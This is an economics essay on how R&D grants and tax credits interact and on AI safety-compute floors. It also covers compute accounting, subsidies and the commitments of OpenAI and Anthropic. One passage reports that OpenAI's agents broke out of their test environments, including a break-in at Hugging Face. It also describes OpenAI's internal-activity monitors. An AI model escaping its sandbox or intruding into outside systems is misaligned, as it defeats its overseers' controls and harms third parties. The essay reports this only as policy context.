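For small companies, Pless measures the gap in R&D between those just under 50 employees and those just over. In any one period, that gap combines the effect of the higher grant rate with any other differences between the two groups. Pless therefore compares the gap before and after the tax credit became more generous, which cancels out differences that stay constant. A change in the gap shows whether the extra 10 percentage points of grant raised R&D more once the credit was higher.

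The tax credit changes at 500 employees, but the grant rules don't. Pless compares how closely companies' R&D moves with their direct subsidies on each side of this limit, to see whether the link is weaker where the credit is larger. Companies with bigger plans win more support, which biases any estimate of a grant's own effect. The comparison still measures how grants and the credit interact, provided that this bias is equally strong on both sides of the limit.

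| | Small companies | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 29 to 71 | 250 to 750 |
| Years | 2005–2017 | 2009–2014 |
| Observations | 1,047 | 1,382 |
| Average R&D a year | £187,000 | £2.8 million |
| Advantage below the size limit | Grant pays 10 points more of the cost | Credit worth 16 points more |
| Result | With a higher credit, the gap in R&D widens by £560,000 | With a higher credit, R&D per pound of direct subsidy falls from £3.85 to about £1 |

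Grants and credits are therefore complements for the small companies and substitutes for the larger ones. The small-company figure covers only research beyond the grant-funded project, because companies could not claim the credit on the project itself. For the larger companies, the higher credit weakens the link between subsidies and R&D by 67 to 75 percent across Pless's checks, compared with half in earlier drafts. The survey behind these figures counts R&D regardless of who pays for it, so a company that does £1 of R&D per pound of subsidy adds no money of its own. Pless's 2019 draft found that the entire reduction was in R&D the companies funded themselves.

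### How solid the British results are

The small-company estimate passes many checks. Pless finds no comparable effect when testing a false year for the credit increase or false grant limits of 5, 10, 15, 85 or 90 employees. Including a wider range of company sizes gives estimates between £470,000 and £655,000. A separate tax break for patent profits began in 2013, but few small companies claimed it, and the effect remains when the industries that used it most are excluded.

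The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 95 percent range runs from about £110,000 to £1 million. In the years before their first grant, only about one in ten companies near the limit has any R&D figure in the database, and Pless counts the missing figures as zero. The average therefore combines many zeros with some large budgets, so a few companies can change the result a lot. Trimming the largest 5 percent of budgets, instead of the usual 1 percent, still gives an estimate of £508,000. But estimates for single years, all measured against 2012, average £271,000 before the change and £537,000 after it, a difference of about half the main estimate. Only 2013 clearly stands out.

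Pless takes the result as evidence of financial constraint, and tests this by splitting the small companies into upper and lower halves on each of three measures: operating profit, funds available for investment, and short-term loans. In the 2021 draft, on each measure, the effect is large for companies that look short of cash and statistically insignificant for the rest. The published version also finds the strongest effects among companies that appear constrained, and finds that the combined subsidies led more companies to begin R&D. The 2019 draft had found extra spending on machinery, equipment and buildings, which are expensive and hard to buy in parts. One would expect the same pattern from the lab with the $10 million cluster. The measures are indirect, though, since a company can have low profits because its product sells badly.

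The 2021 draft goes further and argues, too strongly, that grants and credits can be complements only if companies face financial constraints or relabel other spending as research. The two can be complements even for a company with plenty of cash, because a grant cuts costs by a larger percentage once a credit has lowered them, as in the machine example. The question is how much of the British effect this could explain.

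Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2016), in *Do tax incentives for research increase firm innovation?*, estimate that British R&D rises by about 2.6 percent when its cost falls by 1 percent. Imagine a company that spends 100 on research when a 20 percent tax credit lowers its cost to 80 pence per pound. If the response is the same at every cost level and both subsidies cover the same work, a grant covering a further 10 pence per pound raises its spending by 42. With a 27.7 percent credit, the same grant raises spending by 61. The interaction is the difference, about 20, or a fifth of the original spending. Pless's estimate is three times average spending, far more than price alone can explain. Cash constraints are the most plausible reason for an effect close to that size, but a small positive interaction in another country would not prove that companies there are short of money.

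Relabelling is harder to rule out. Pless finds no significant fall in ordinary investment, but the margin of error includes a fall of more than £500,000. The 2021 draft reports a rise in productivity, which is better evidence that at least some of the research was real.

The result for larger companies also has weaknesses. Equipment and buildings for research generally did not qualify for the credit, so a higher credit should not have weakened the effect of grants on that spending. Pless finds no statistically significant change in that effect, but the estimate falls from 22 pence per pound of subsidy to 3 pence, a larger percentage drop than for the research that did qualify. A check on the years before the size limit applied is also inconclusive. The estimated difference between companies above and below 500 employees is close to zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true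 difference could be as large as the later effect.

In her *Discussion* of the study, Stantcheva (2019) summarises the explanation for the larger companies as subsidies for inframarginal projects, which the companies would have carried out anyway. That can't be the full explanation, because the more generous credit alone raised their R&D by about £1 million a year. It seems more likely that each subsidy works on its own but that combining them has diminishing returns.

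Britain's 2024 decision to let grant-funded research qualify for the tax credit also removes one reason for the two subsidies to replace each other, so repeating the study today might show less substitution among larger companies.

### Belgium and the other studies

Belgian data suggest the opposite for smaller companies. Angelino, Czarnitzki and Hovdan (2024), in *R&D Grants and R&D Tax Credits in Belgium*, followed 2,867 companies in Flanders from 2014 to 2020. The typical company had about 54 employees. The regional government awards the grants after expert review. The main federal credit lets companies keep most of the income tax they withhold from researchers' wages.

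In a standard comparison of the same companies over time, a grant alone is associated with about 31 percent more research staff, a credit alone with 40 percent more, and both together with 45 percent more, which is less than the 71 percent from adding the two separate effects. Angelino and colleagues found the same kind of overlap after matching supported companies with similar unsupported ones. They caution that standard comparisons like the first one can mislead because, when companies enter a scheme in different years, those already in it can serve as the comparison group for the newcomers.

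Timing may explain why the Belgian credit had a different result. It reduces a company's payroll bill immediately, even if the company makes a loss, so it relieves a cash shortage much as a grant does. A British company had to finance its research first and claim the credit later, and a grant could fill that gap. This would explain why grants and tax credits were substitutes for small companies in Belgium but complements in Britain, though nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly.

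The wider literature is just as divided. Angelino and colleagues report that grants and tax credits reinforced each other among small and medium-sized companies in Korea, and in OECD data from 17 countries. In Norway, companies new to research gained from the combination, but those that did research regularly did not. Petrin and Radicic (2023), in *Instrument policy mix and firm size*, found no statistically significant interaction between the two supports in how likely Spanish manufacturers of any size were to introduce new products or processes.

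Part of the disagreement comes from how companies end up with grants. In the Flemish data, research staff make up 3.5 percent of the workforce at companies with no support, 10.5 percent at those with only a grant, 18 percent at those with only a credit and 26.3 percent at those with both. If the effects of the two supports added up, the last figure would be 25 percent, so the raw averages suggest that they reinforce each other slightly. Following the same companies over time instead gives a small negative interaction. Even that method can't fully separate the effect of the supports from companies' existing plans, because a company about to expand its research has good reason to apply for both in the same year.

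The studies also differ in the amount of support. The Belgian analysis records only whether a company had a grant, so a few thousand euros count the same as the maximum of €8 million a year. In France, according to the survey by Angelino and colleagues, medium-sized grants appeared ineffective for companies that already had the credit, while the largest recipients showed some additional research. In Britain, the extra effect for small companies shrank by about £130,000 with each grant a company had won, though the estimate is imprecise. After enough grants, a small company is presumably no longer short of cash and may behave like the larger ones.

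The unit of measurement also matters. In Belgium, the overlap is clear in percentages, but in headcount it is less than half an employee and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Percentages give one hire at a small company the same weight as dozens at a large one, so they are useful for describing a typical company. Headcount is more useful to a government that wants a certain total amount of research or compute.

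Studies find weaker effects on the results of R&D than on R&D spending. In Belgium, tax credits were associated with a larger share of sales from new or improved products, but grants had no clear effect, alone or combined with credits. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), a review of about twenty years of research, concludes that grants and credits both raise private R&D, but that their effects on innovation and productivity are less certain. The review considers grants and credits separately and doesn't cover their combined effect.

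Fornaro also describes an earlier meta-regression, a statistical analysis that pooled the results of 52 studies and corrected for journals' preference for striking findings. After the correction, public money did not reduce private R&D, but it did not increase it much either. If a single subsidy usually adds only a little, an interaction worth three times a company's average research budget is unusual, and few governments should count on repeating it.

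### What this predicts for AI companies

If subsidies reinforce each other because companies are short of cash, combined subsidies for compute should add most at small commercial labs and least at rich cloud companies. Most of the money probably goes to the companies where it adds least. Rao and Simcoe (2026), in *Tax Incentives for Research and Development*, find growing evidence that small companies respond more strongly to research credits, while large multinationals account for most of the cost. State data-centre exemptions also tilt AI support toward large companies because they require minimum investments.

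The prediction for cloud companies is an extrapolation. Pless's larger companies spend a few million pounds a year on research, and the credit covered mostly salaries and other running costs, whereas compute subsidies pay for machines. Cash-rich companies should still buy somewhat more when machines get cheaper, as the larger British companies did more research when the credit rose. What the British study casts doubt on is the assumption that a government can add up the separate effects of a grant and a credit. Suppose a grant alone would lead a cloud company to add 10 megawatts of computing capacity and a credit alone another 10. If the credit weakens the grant's effect by 70 percent, as it roughly did in Britain, the two together add 13 megawatts and the government pays for both. (The megawatts are invented.)

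University groups are a different case, and Pless excluded academic institutions from the data. A university usually pays no tax on its research, so a tax credit is of little use to it. It would instead combine two grants, such as a compute voucher and money for staff. These may well reinforce each other, because a group needs both chips and researchers to use them. But studies of grants and tax credits don't test whether these inputs complement each other.

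Debt could make even a very large builder behave like a small lab. Suppose a data-centre company has $3 billion of its own, and lenders will finance 70 percent of whatever it builds. If subsidies pay a share s of the cost during construction, the most it can build is

$3 billion / (1 − 0.7 − s).

That is $10 billion with no subsidy, $12 billion with one subsidy of 5 percent and $15 billion with two. Each subsidy alone adds $2 billion and the pair adds $5 billion, so they are complements. This holds only if the company has $15 billion worth of profitable projects, lenders don't reduce their share because a subsidy is available, and the extra demand doesn't just push up the price of chips. The sign that a company is constrained is that lenders refuse its next loan or charge far more for it. Borrowing alone doesn't show this, since a profitable cloud company may issue bonds because they are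 cheap, and could build just as much without the subsidies.

Frontier developers may fit the prediction worst. One with thousands of employees is far above both British size limits, which are a stand-in for access to money, yet it can be short of cash if it spends all it can raise on its next model. The form of the credit may then determine whether it reinforces a grant. The American research credit can only reduce tax that a company owes, and Jerry Coughter, writing for the innovation group SSTI, reports that companies can use only about 56 percent of its value immediately, compared with 97 percent for research deductions. A developer without taxable profit is like the lab whose credit comes too late to pay for the cluster. A credit paid in cash, as the chip-manufacturing credit can be, would be much more likely to reinforce a grant.

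Money can also move from rich companies to poor ones. Fornaro describes research in which tax credits encouraged large companies to buy start-ups that couldn't use the credits themselves, and the start-ups then did more research. Similarly, if a subsidy leads a cloud company to invest more in an AI developer that is short of cash, the extra spending appears in the developer's accounts, so a study of the cloud company alone would miss it.

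The effect of stacked subsidies on safety depends on which project a constrained lab starts next. Subsidies for general compute let the lab do more of what it already wanted to do, which may be training a more capable model. The kind of support could also make some difference. Research Money's *OECD analysis finds new evidence for balancing direct and indirect support* reports that direct support tends to favour research, while tax relief favours development. In the same article, the economist John Lester objects that the OECD counts government purchases as direct support, which makes the comparison less reliable. If the finding holds, grants are better than general tax credits for funding safety research whose results are far from a product.

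A government could test these predictions by setting different size limits for its compute vouchers and its tax credits, as Britain did by accident. A small sample would make the results imprecise. The British estimate could have been £450,000 higher or lower even with more than a thousand observations of small companies, and far fewer AI labs are likely to be close to any one limit.

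## How a minimum safety share works and how it is counted

A subsidy for general compute lets a developer do more of what it already planned, while a spending floor is meant to make it devote a larger share of its spending to safety. Whether the floor has that effect depends on what the law measures and which work counts as safety.

### Amounts, shares and caps

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute. It uses 60 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 35 to serve paying customers. The table shows what four possible rules would require of it.

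| Rule | Safety compute required now | The same, if all its compute doubles | Way to comply without more safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 units for safety | 10 | 10 | None |
| At least 10% of research compute | 6.5 | 13 | Do less capability research |
| At least 10% of all compute | 10 | 20 | Own less compute |
| At most 50% of compute for capabilities | None | None | Serve more customers |

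The fixed amount and the share of all compute each add 5 units of safety work now, while the share of research adds only 1.5. The developer could even meet the research share without adding any safety work, by moving 15 units from capability research to serving customers. That would leave 50 units of research, including the existing 5 units of safety work. People who want slower capability research might welcome this, but the safety researchers would get no more compute.

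A fixed amount constrains a company less as it grows. If this developer keeps giving 5 percent of its compute to safety, it will give the required 10 units anyway once it has 200 units in total, and the rule stops binding. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had this weakness, because its 20 percent applied to the compute the company had secured by then. If a company sets aside 20,000 of its 100,000 chips for safety and then doubles its fleet every year, the safety share falls to 10 percent after one year and 2.5 percent after three.

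A share keeps pace with growth, and it works like a surcharge. If a fraction f of research has to be safety work, then every unit of capability research needs

f / (1 − f)

units of safety research beside it. That is 0.11 units for a 10 percent floor, 0.33 for 25 percent and 0.5 for one third. If the developer gets no benefit from the safety work, its capability research becomes 11, 33 or 50 percent more expensive. If it values each dollar of safety work at 60 cents, a 10 percent floor adds only about 4 percent. When the floor is a share of all compute, the same surcharge falls on the chips that serve customers, so the developer has no new reason to move chips from capability research to customers.

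It also matters whether the law counts money or chips. A research budget includes salaries, so a developer can meet a spending minimum while giving safety a smaller share of its compute. Suppose it spends $8 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on researchers, and has to devote 10 percent of the total to safety. It could spend $600 million on safety staff and $400 million on compute for them, which is 5 percent of its research compute. If the minimum is set in chip-hours instead, a company can assign the chips to safety and hire hardly anyone to use them.

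Under the 50 percent cap in the table, the developer has 10 units to spare and would probably sell them to customers.

### The proposals and where they stand

The best-known early proposal is the one-third share that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They asked both large technology companies and public funders to meet it. The share also covers ethical use, which makes it broader than most later proposals. It was a moral appeal, and no government appears to have made it law.

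Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act in California would be a law, but its strength is still unknown. KALW gives no percentage, and the phrase "a percentage of their research" could refer to money, staff or compute. These can differ widely, as the example of the $10 billion research budget shows. The details may become clear soon, since the California legislature returns on 7 December 2026.

The state's own November recommendations concern capabilities. According to Wiblin, the cap on compute for AI-run AI research would apply only if the state judged the risk unacceptable, and companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the plan's standards, outside verification, incident reports and shutdown powers, but did not mention the cap. A law passed next year would take effect in January 2028, unless it passed as an urgency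 measure, which needs two thirds of both houses and applies as soon as the governor signs it.

The cap could make a safety floor harder to meet. AI agents can do safety research too, and as they do more of it, a developer that fills its safety quota with automated research would use up its allowance under the cap. A law with both rules would need to exempt safety work from the cap, and someone would have to decide what counts as safety work.

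The most detailed proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that developers use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research and at least 70 percent to serve outside customers. Auditors would check that each developer publishes the code and results of everything it runs on the safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. They would not have to separate safety research from capability research. A developer that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Developers could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

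The minimums of 25 percent of compute for safety and 70 percent for customers leave 5 percent for capability research. The proposal assumes that the safety work also advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Most of the slowdown comes from the customer minimum, because the safety minimum alone would allow a developer to spend 75 percent on capabilities if it served few customers.

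Publication has its own drawbacks. AI Futures Project concedes that a developer would keep its best production code out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real systems. It therefore suggests starting at about 5 percent, a share low enough to be tolerable even if the company effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and raising the minimum once the rules work. Publication also conflicts with part of its case for slowing American developers, which is that Chinese companies would have less to copy. Any capability advance made with the safety compute would be public, so Chinese companies could copy it immediately, and the proposal doesn't resolve this.

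### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done without a law

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told *MIT Technology Review* that the company had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. The interview, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), followed a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

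The figure measures a change, so it can't be compared directly with a floor. If safety had 3 percent of OpenAI's compute before, it now has 8 to 13 percent. If it had 10 percent, it now has 15 to 20 percent. A 10 percent floor might require OpenAI to give safety more compute in the first case, but would not in the second.

Monitoring could account for the entire shift. In August, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported how much compute the new system adds. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 percent is relative to the compute used for the monitored inference (running a model, as opposed to training it), not to OpenAI's total compute. Detectors that need little compute examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to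 AI agents for a closer look. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all models above a certain capability during reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and during evaluations with tools.

Monitoring inference in this way would take 5 percent of a company's total compute if the monitored inference used a quarter of that total, and 10 percent if it used half. Mark Chen's range is therefore consistent with a large increase in safety research or with none. The monitoring is valuable, especially after the summer's incidents, but it is a safeguard for the models a company has now and may reveal little about how to build safer ones.

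Anthropic has announced changes to schedules and staff. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that proposed legislation and listed steps the company was taking on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. Smaller research projects continue during the delay. The company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is transferring more than 100 others. The steps that Mynavi News lists do not include a share of compute.

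An outsider can easily verify a delay but learns little from it about safety spending, because the chips that would have trained the new model can instead serve customers, run safety experiments or prepare data for January. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers six weeks a real sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January.

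Anthropic is also testing a rule that resembles a safety floor measured in time. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make the next one more capable. Its safety and security researchers may use the model during those days, once the company has found it safe for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days. If a developer finished such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would reserve its newest model for safety and security work about 12 percent of the time, and a 60- to 90-day wait would do so 50 to 75 percent of the time. Completion dates are easier to check than chip-hours, but someone still has to distinguish safety and security research from capability research during the wait.

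In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's actions first steps that it hopes to formalise. The five principles he proposes for legislation cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, the waiting period, and a power to block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities, but none of them is a minimum safety share. He doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his warning against trusting large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution".

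OpenAI's 2023 pledge is a good reason to take that warning seriously. Many readers understood the 20 percent as a promise to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced at the same time. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and wrote that summer that the commitment had always been for safety work across the whole company, over several years. Since OpenAI had not published a definition of safety work or an account of its compute, outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

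### Counting the compute

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says compute use is hard to audit because it has no equivalent of the common accounting principles that let investors compare companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a standard for compute with four steps.

A company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records the owner, chip type, hours, code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, whether for customers or the company's own use, it records the model, the amount of text, the account that made the request, and whether the results are used in training.

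Then the company converts its chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs. The conversion can change the safety share. Suppose the safety team has 1,000 older chips and the capability teams have 3,000 new ones. If a new chip does the work of 2.5 old ones, the safety team has 25 percent of the chips but less than 12 percent of the computing power.

AI classifiers and human reviewers do the sorting together. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes models at all more capable as capabilities compute, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that a sharp definition is hard, but their priority is that no company can gain much capability from work it reports as something else. In their example of a finished account, capability research takes 64 percent of compute, serving customers 19 percent, classifiers that check for misuse 4 percent and other research 4 percent. Another 2 percent both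 serves customers and supplies training material, and the remaining 7 percent is idle.

It isn't obvious what the safety share of this company is. The table gives six answers, calculated from the example.

| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of compute in use | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research without capability gains | 4.0% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus misuse classifiers | 8.0% | 8.6% | 11.1% |

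The last column adds the classifiers to the research total in the second row. A 5 percent floor would bind under two of these definitions and a 10 percent floor under five. A legislator who negotiates the percentage but leaves the definition to a later regulation therefore leaves most of the decision open. Even the 4 percent figure may overstate safety research, because the category also includes any other research with little effect on capabilities.

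The example's definition, which counts every mixed project as capabilities, suits a cap on capability research better than a floor on safety spending. It is prudent for a cap because it leaves out no capability research. Under a floor, though, a project that makes models both safer and more useful earns no credit, however much it adds to safety. Developers would then favour safety work with no commercial value, and might drop some of the best projects. If every mixed project counted as safety instead, a developer could meet the floor with work it was already going to do for profit. AI Futures Project describes a compromise, in which auditors confirm that the work is safety research, estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights in it, and adjust the floor to match.

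Monitoring raises a similar problem. If the law counts it as safety, a developer meets part of its quota just by monitoring the models it runs. If the law counts it only in the total, each chip used for monitoring increases the amount of safety research the developer must do, which gives it a reason to monitor less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that accounting rules should avoid discouraging responsible risk mitigation. The paper is about laws that apply above a certain level of cost or compute, but the same principle applies here. The simplest solution is probably to require monitoring separately and exclude it from both the safety amount and the total.

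The third step is disclosure. Dean and Larsen imagine a report every two weeks that gives the compute shares, the method, the conversion rates between chips, the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error. The report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, which the company picks at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category is really capability research, readers have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one mislabelled project in a report. If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance is about 45 percent for one report and 91 percent over four. These figures assume that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

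At first, the report could go into the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires developers to publish. But a company can treat that law as paperwork. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 while keeping another that it takes more seriously. Dean and Larsen want to move the figures as soon as possible to a place where false statements bring real liability, such as a company's financial reports. This became more practical for Anthropic when it became a listed company on 19 November.

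In the final step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Developers could still evade the count by moving work to computers it doesn't cover or by mislabeling the work. Dean and Larsen do not consider their basic scheme robust enough to enforce a slowdown, when companies would have much to gain from cheating. They argue that further measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even then. That figure is an estimate based on a proposed design, and no developer appears to have run the scheme yet.

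The 6 percent error could mean 6 percentage points of all compute or 6 percent of each category. If it means percentage points, an auditor could still easily detect the slowdown in the paper's illustration, where capabilities fall from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. The error would also be acceptable for a 25 percent safety floor, since a company that reported 25 percent would have a true share between 19 and 31 percent. But a company that reported 5 percent could be doing no safety research at all, so small floors, which are the easiest to pass, would be the hardest to enforce with this method. If the error is instead relative to each category, a reported 5 percent would mean at least 4.7 percent, and small floors would not have this problem.

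### What companies did under other minimums

Minimum spending rules are common in other industries, and economists have measured how companies respond to them. India has the closest thing to a general spending floor. The Companies Act of 2013 set a minimum for company spending on social causes such as education and health, equal to 2 percent of average net profit over the previous three years. It applied to companies with at least 5 billion rupees in net worth, 10 billion in sales or 50 million in net profit. At first a company could spend less if it explained why, and penalties came later.

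In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2018), Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna compared companies on both sides of these limits before and after the law. Companies that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their social spending, even though the law let them explain why they fell short instead. But large companies that had been spending more than 2 percent cut back. The most likely reasons are that 2 percent became the normal amount and that generosity impresses people less when the law requires it.

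The same response could cancel much of the effect of an AI safety floor. Suppose three developers of equal size devote 3, 6 and 14 percent of their compute to safety, and the law sets a minimum of 10 percent. The first two add 7 and 4 points, for a total of 11. If the third drops to the minimum, its 4-point cut offsets over a third of that gain. The third developer may also have been doing the best safety work. A law could forbid companies to spend less on safety than they did the year before, but a developer that expected such a rule would hesitate to raise its safety share now, because it could never lower that share again.

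American health insurers face a similar quota and can choose how to fill it. Since 2011 they have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums (85 percent for large employers' plans) on medical claims and quality improvement, and refund the difference if they fall short. Under the 80 percent minimum, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $73 in claims can either refund $7 to its customers or let its claims rise by $7. It keeps $20 either way, so it has little reason to resist when a hospital asks for more.

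Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone tested this in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019). They compared insurers that had to make large changes under the new rule with insurers that had to make none. Claims rose almost one for one with an insurer's distance below the minimum. The increase was 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market. Premiums, which the rule was supposed to reduce, did not change.

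The insurers obeyed the rule, and it raised costs. Higher claims may have paid for more care or for the same care at higher prices, and both count as compliance under a law that measures spending in dollars. A safety floor in dollars would have the same flaw. A developer that buys compute from a cloud company with a stake in the developer could accept a higher price and report more safety spending without running any more experiments. A floor in chip-hours would prevent this, but it would require something like Dean and Larsen's accounts.

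The best measurement of relabelling comes from China, which taxes approved high-technology companies at 15 percent of profit instead of the usual 25 if their research spending reaches a set share of sales. Since a reform in 2008, that share has been 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones. Companies are rewarded for reaching the minimum rather than legally required to reach it, but the consequences change just as abruptly at the threshold. A medium-sized company with sales of 100 million yuan and a profit of 10 million saves about 1 million in tax by reaching 4 percent. If it already spends 3.5 percent of sales on research, reaching the minimum costs another 500,000.

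Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues studied the tax records in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021). An unusually large number of companies reported research spending just above the threshold for their size. At that same threshold, their other administrative expenses dropped relative to sales, as would happen if companies had relabelled ordinary office costs as research. Using a model of how companies choose between real research and relabelling, the researchers estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled. By that estimate, most of the research was real, and the model also implies that it made companies more productive.

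An AI regulator could look for the same sign, but only with figures from before the floor began. If a developer's safety share jumps to 10.1 percent in the month the law takes effect, while its evaluation or data-cleaning work shrinks by the same amount, the auditor has reason to check whether the developer relabeled that work as safety. This is a strong argument for requiring the disclosures about a year before the floor. The quarterly reports in California's recommendations would supply the earlier figures, even if the legislature never adopts a cap.

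### Why a crude rule may still be worth having

Simulations by Zhao Chen and colleagues also favour minimums, because a threshold raised research more effectively than a tax credit when relabelling was common. A credit pays for every yuan that a company relabels, whereas a company that has crossed a threshold gains nothing by relabelling more. The ease of relabelling spending as safety research may therefore be a stronger objection to a tax credit than to a minimum, although people often raise it against minimums.

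Floors are also simpler than the main alternative, in which experts estimate how dangerous each company's work is and the government sets a limit on the risk. AI Futures Project prefers a risk limit in principle, because a fixed division of compute gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak, and the group would rather slow down later, when the danger is greatest. But a risk limit depends on able assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies, and it may lead companies to neglect research that is useful only in the long run. A floor funds that research regardless of the current risk estimate.

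A single public number is easy for employees, customers and journalists to follow, and it would have settled the argument over OpenAI's 20 percent. It also gives officials less room for favouritism. AI Futures Project points out that a compute rule applies to every frontier company, so a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes.

The same percentage can burden developers very differently. Suppose one developer uses 80 percent of its compute for customers, 15 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety, while a rival uses 30, 65 and 5 percent. If both must raise safety to 10 percent of all compute and take the increase from capability research, the first loses a third of that research and the second a thirteenth. If the floor is instead 10 percent of research compute, the first developer already exceeds it, with 25 percent, and only the rival, with about 7 percent, falls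 short. Companies will probably lobby at least as hard over which compute the percentage is measured against as over the percentage itself.

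## What happens when a subsidy meets a spending floor

A spending floor makes capability research more expensive because the developer has to buy safety compute to go with it, while a compute subsidy makes it cheaper. A developer that faces both responds to the combined price, so a government can pass a strict-looking floor and cancel its effect on capability research with a tax credit in another law.

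### The full price of capabilities compute

The following example uses invented numbers and leaves a lot out. A developer uses compute only for capabilities and safety, and pays the same price, r, for both. It gets no benefit from safety compute, so it buys none unless the law requires it. It has no rivals, and chip makers will sell it any quantity at price r.

If a share m of the developer's compute must go to safety, the surcharge on capabilities compute is m / (1 − m), and its full price is

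r + r × m / (1 − m) = r / (1 − m).

If compute costs 1 per unit and the safety spending floor is 25 percent, the minimum that AI Futures Project suggests, a developer must buy a third of a unit of safety compute for each unit of capabilities compute. The full price of a unit of capabilities compute is then 1.333.

Now the government adds a 30 percent tax credit for safety compute. The required third of a unit of safety compute costs 0.233 instead of 0.333, and the full price of a unit of capabilities compute falls to 1.233. The safety credit also makes capabilities compute cheaper because the law requires developers to buy the two together. If the 30 percent credit covers all compute, the full price falls to 0.933, which is less than capabilities compute cost before either policy, even though it includes the safety compute.

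A credit at rate s on all compute makes the full price of capabilities compute r × (1 − s) / (1 − m), which equals r when s equals m. A 25 percent credit on all compute therefore cancels the effect of a 25 percent floor on that price. A safety credit is weaker because it applies only to the share m. With a 25 percent floor, the 30 percent safety credit has the same effect as a 7.5 percent credit on all compute, and a safety credit would have to reach 100 percent to cancel the floor's effect.

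The quantities depend on how strongly the developer responds to price. The table assumes unit-elastic demand, so the developer buys 1/p units of capabilities compute at a full price of p and always spends the same amount of its own money.

| Policy | Full price of capabilities compute | Capabilities compute | Safety compute | Cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
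| 25% floor | 1.333 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Floor and 30% credit on safety compute | 1.233 | 0.811 | 0.270 | 0.081 |
| Floor and 25% credit on all compute | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Floor and 30% credit on all compute | 0.933 | 1.071 | 0.357 | 0.429 |

In this example, both kinds of credit produce safety compute only when there is a floor, so each credit and the floor are complements for safety. But whichever kind of compute the credit is for, each dollar of public money adds 75 cents of capabilities compute and 25 cents of safety compute. If the government had instead spent the 0.081 on safety compute for universities, it would have got 0.081 units of safety compute, compared with 0.020 from the safety credit.

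In the row with the 25 percent credit, taxpayers pay 0.333, the entire cost of the safety compute. The floor then costs the developer nothing, and the developer does as much capability research as it would with no policy.

A developer whose demand is twice as sensitive to price would cut capabilities compute to 0.56 under the floor alone and raise it to 1.15 with the 30 percent general credit. For a developer half as sensitive, the figures are 0.87 and 1.04. A 25 percent credit cancels the floor's effect in every case because it returns the price to its original level.

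The comparison with no policy can mislead when the subsidy came first, as it has for AI. A developer that already gets 30 percent off all compute buys 1.429 units for capabilities. A new 25 percent floor on safety spending cuts that to 1.071 units, which slows capability research from its current level.

Subsidies large enough to cancel a floor are plausible. An exemption from a 6 percent sales tax lowers the price of a server by 5.7 percent. If servers are the whole cost of compute, that slightly more than offsets the 5 percent floor that AI Futures Project would start with. The 35 percent credit that OpenAI requested for AI data centres would make compute 28 percent cheaper if buildings and equipment make up 80 percent of its cost and sellers pass on the whole credit. That would outweigh a 25 percent floor. With a one-third floor, the share that Bengio and colleagues called for, it would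 reduce the surcharge from 50 percent to 8 percent.

### Developers above the floor, and floors set as an amount

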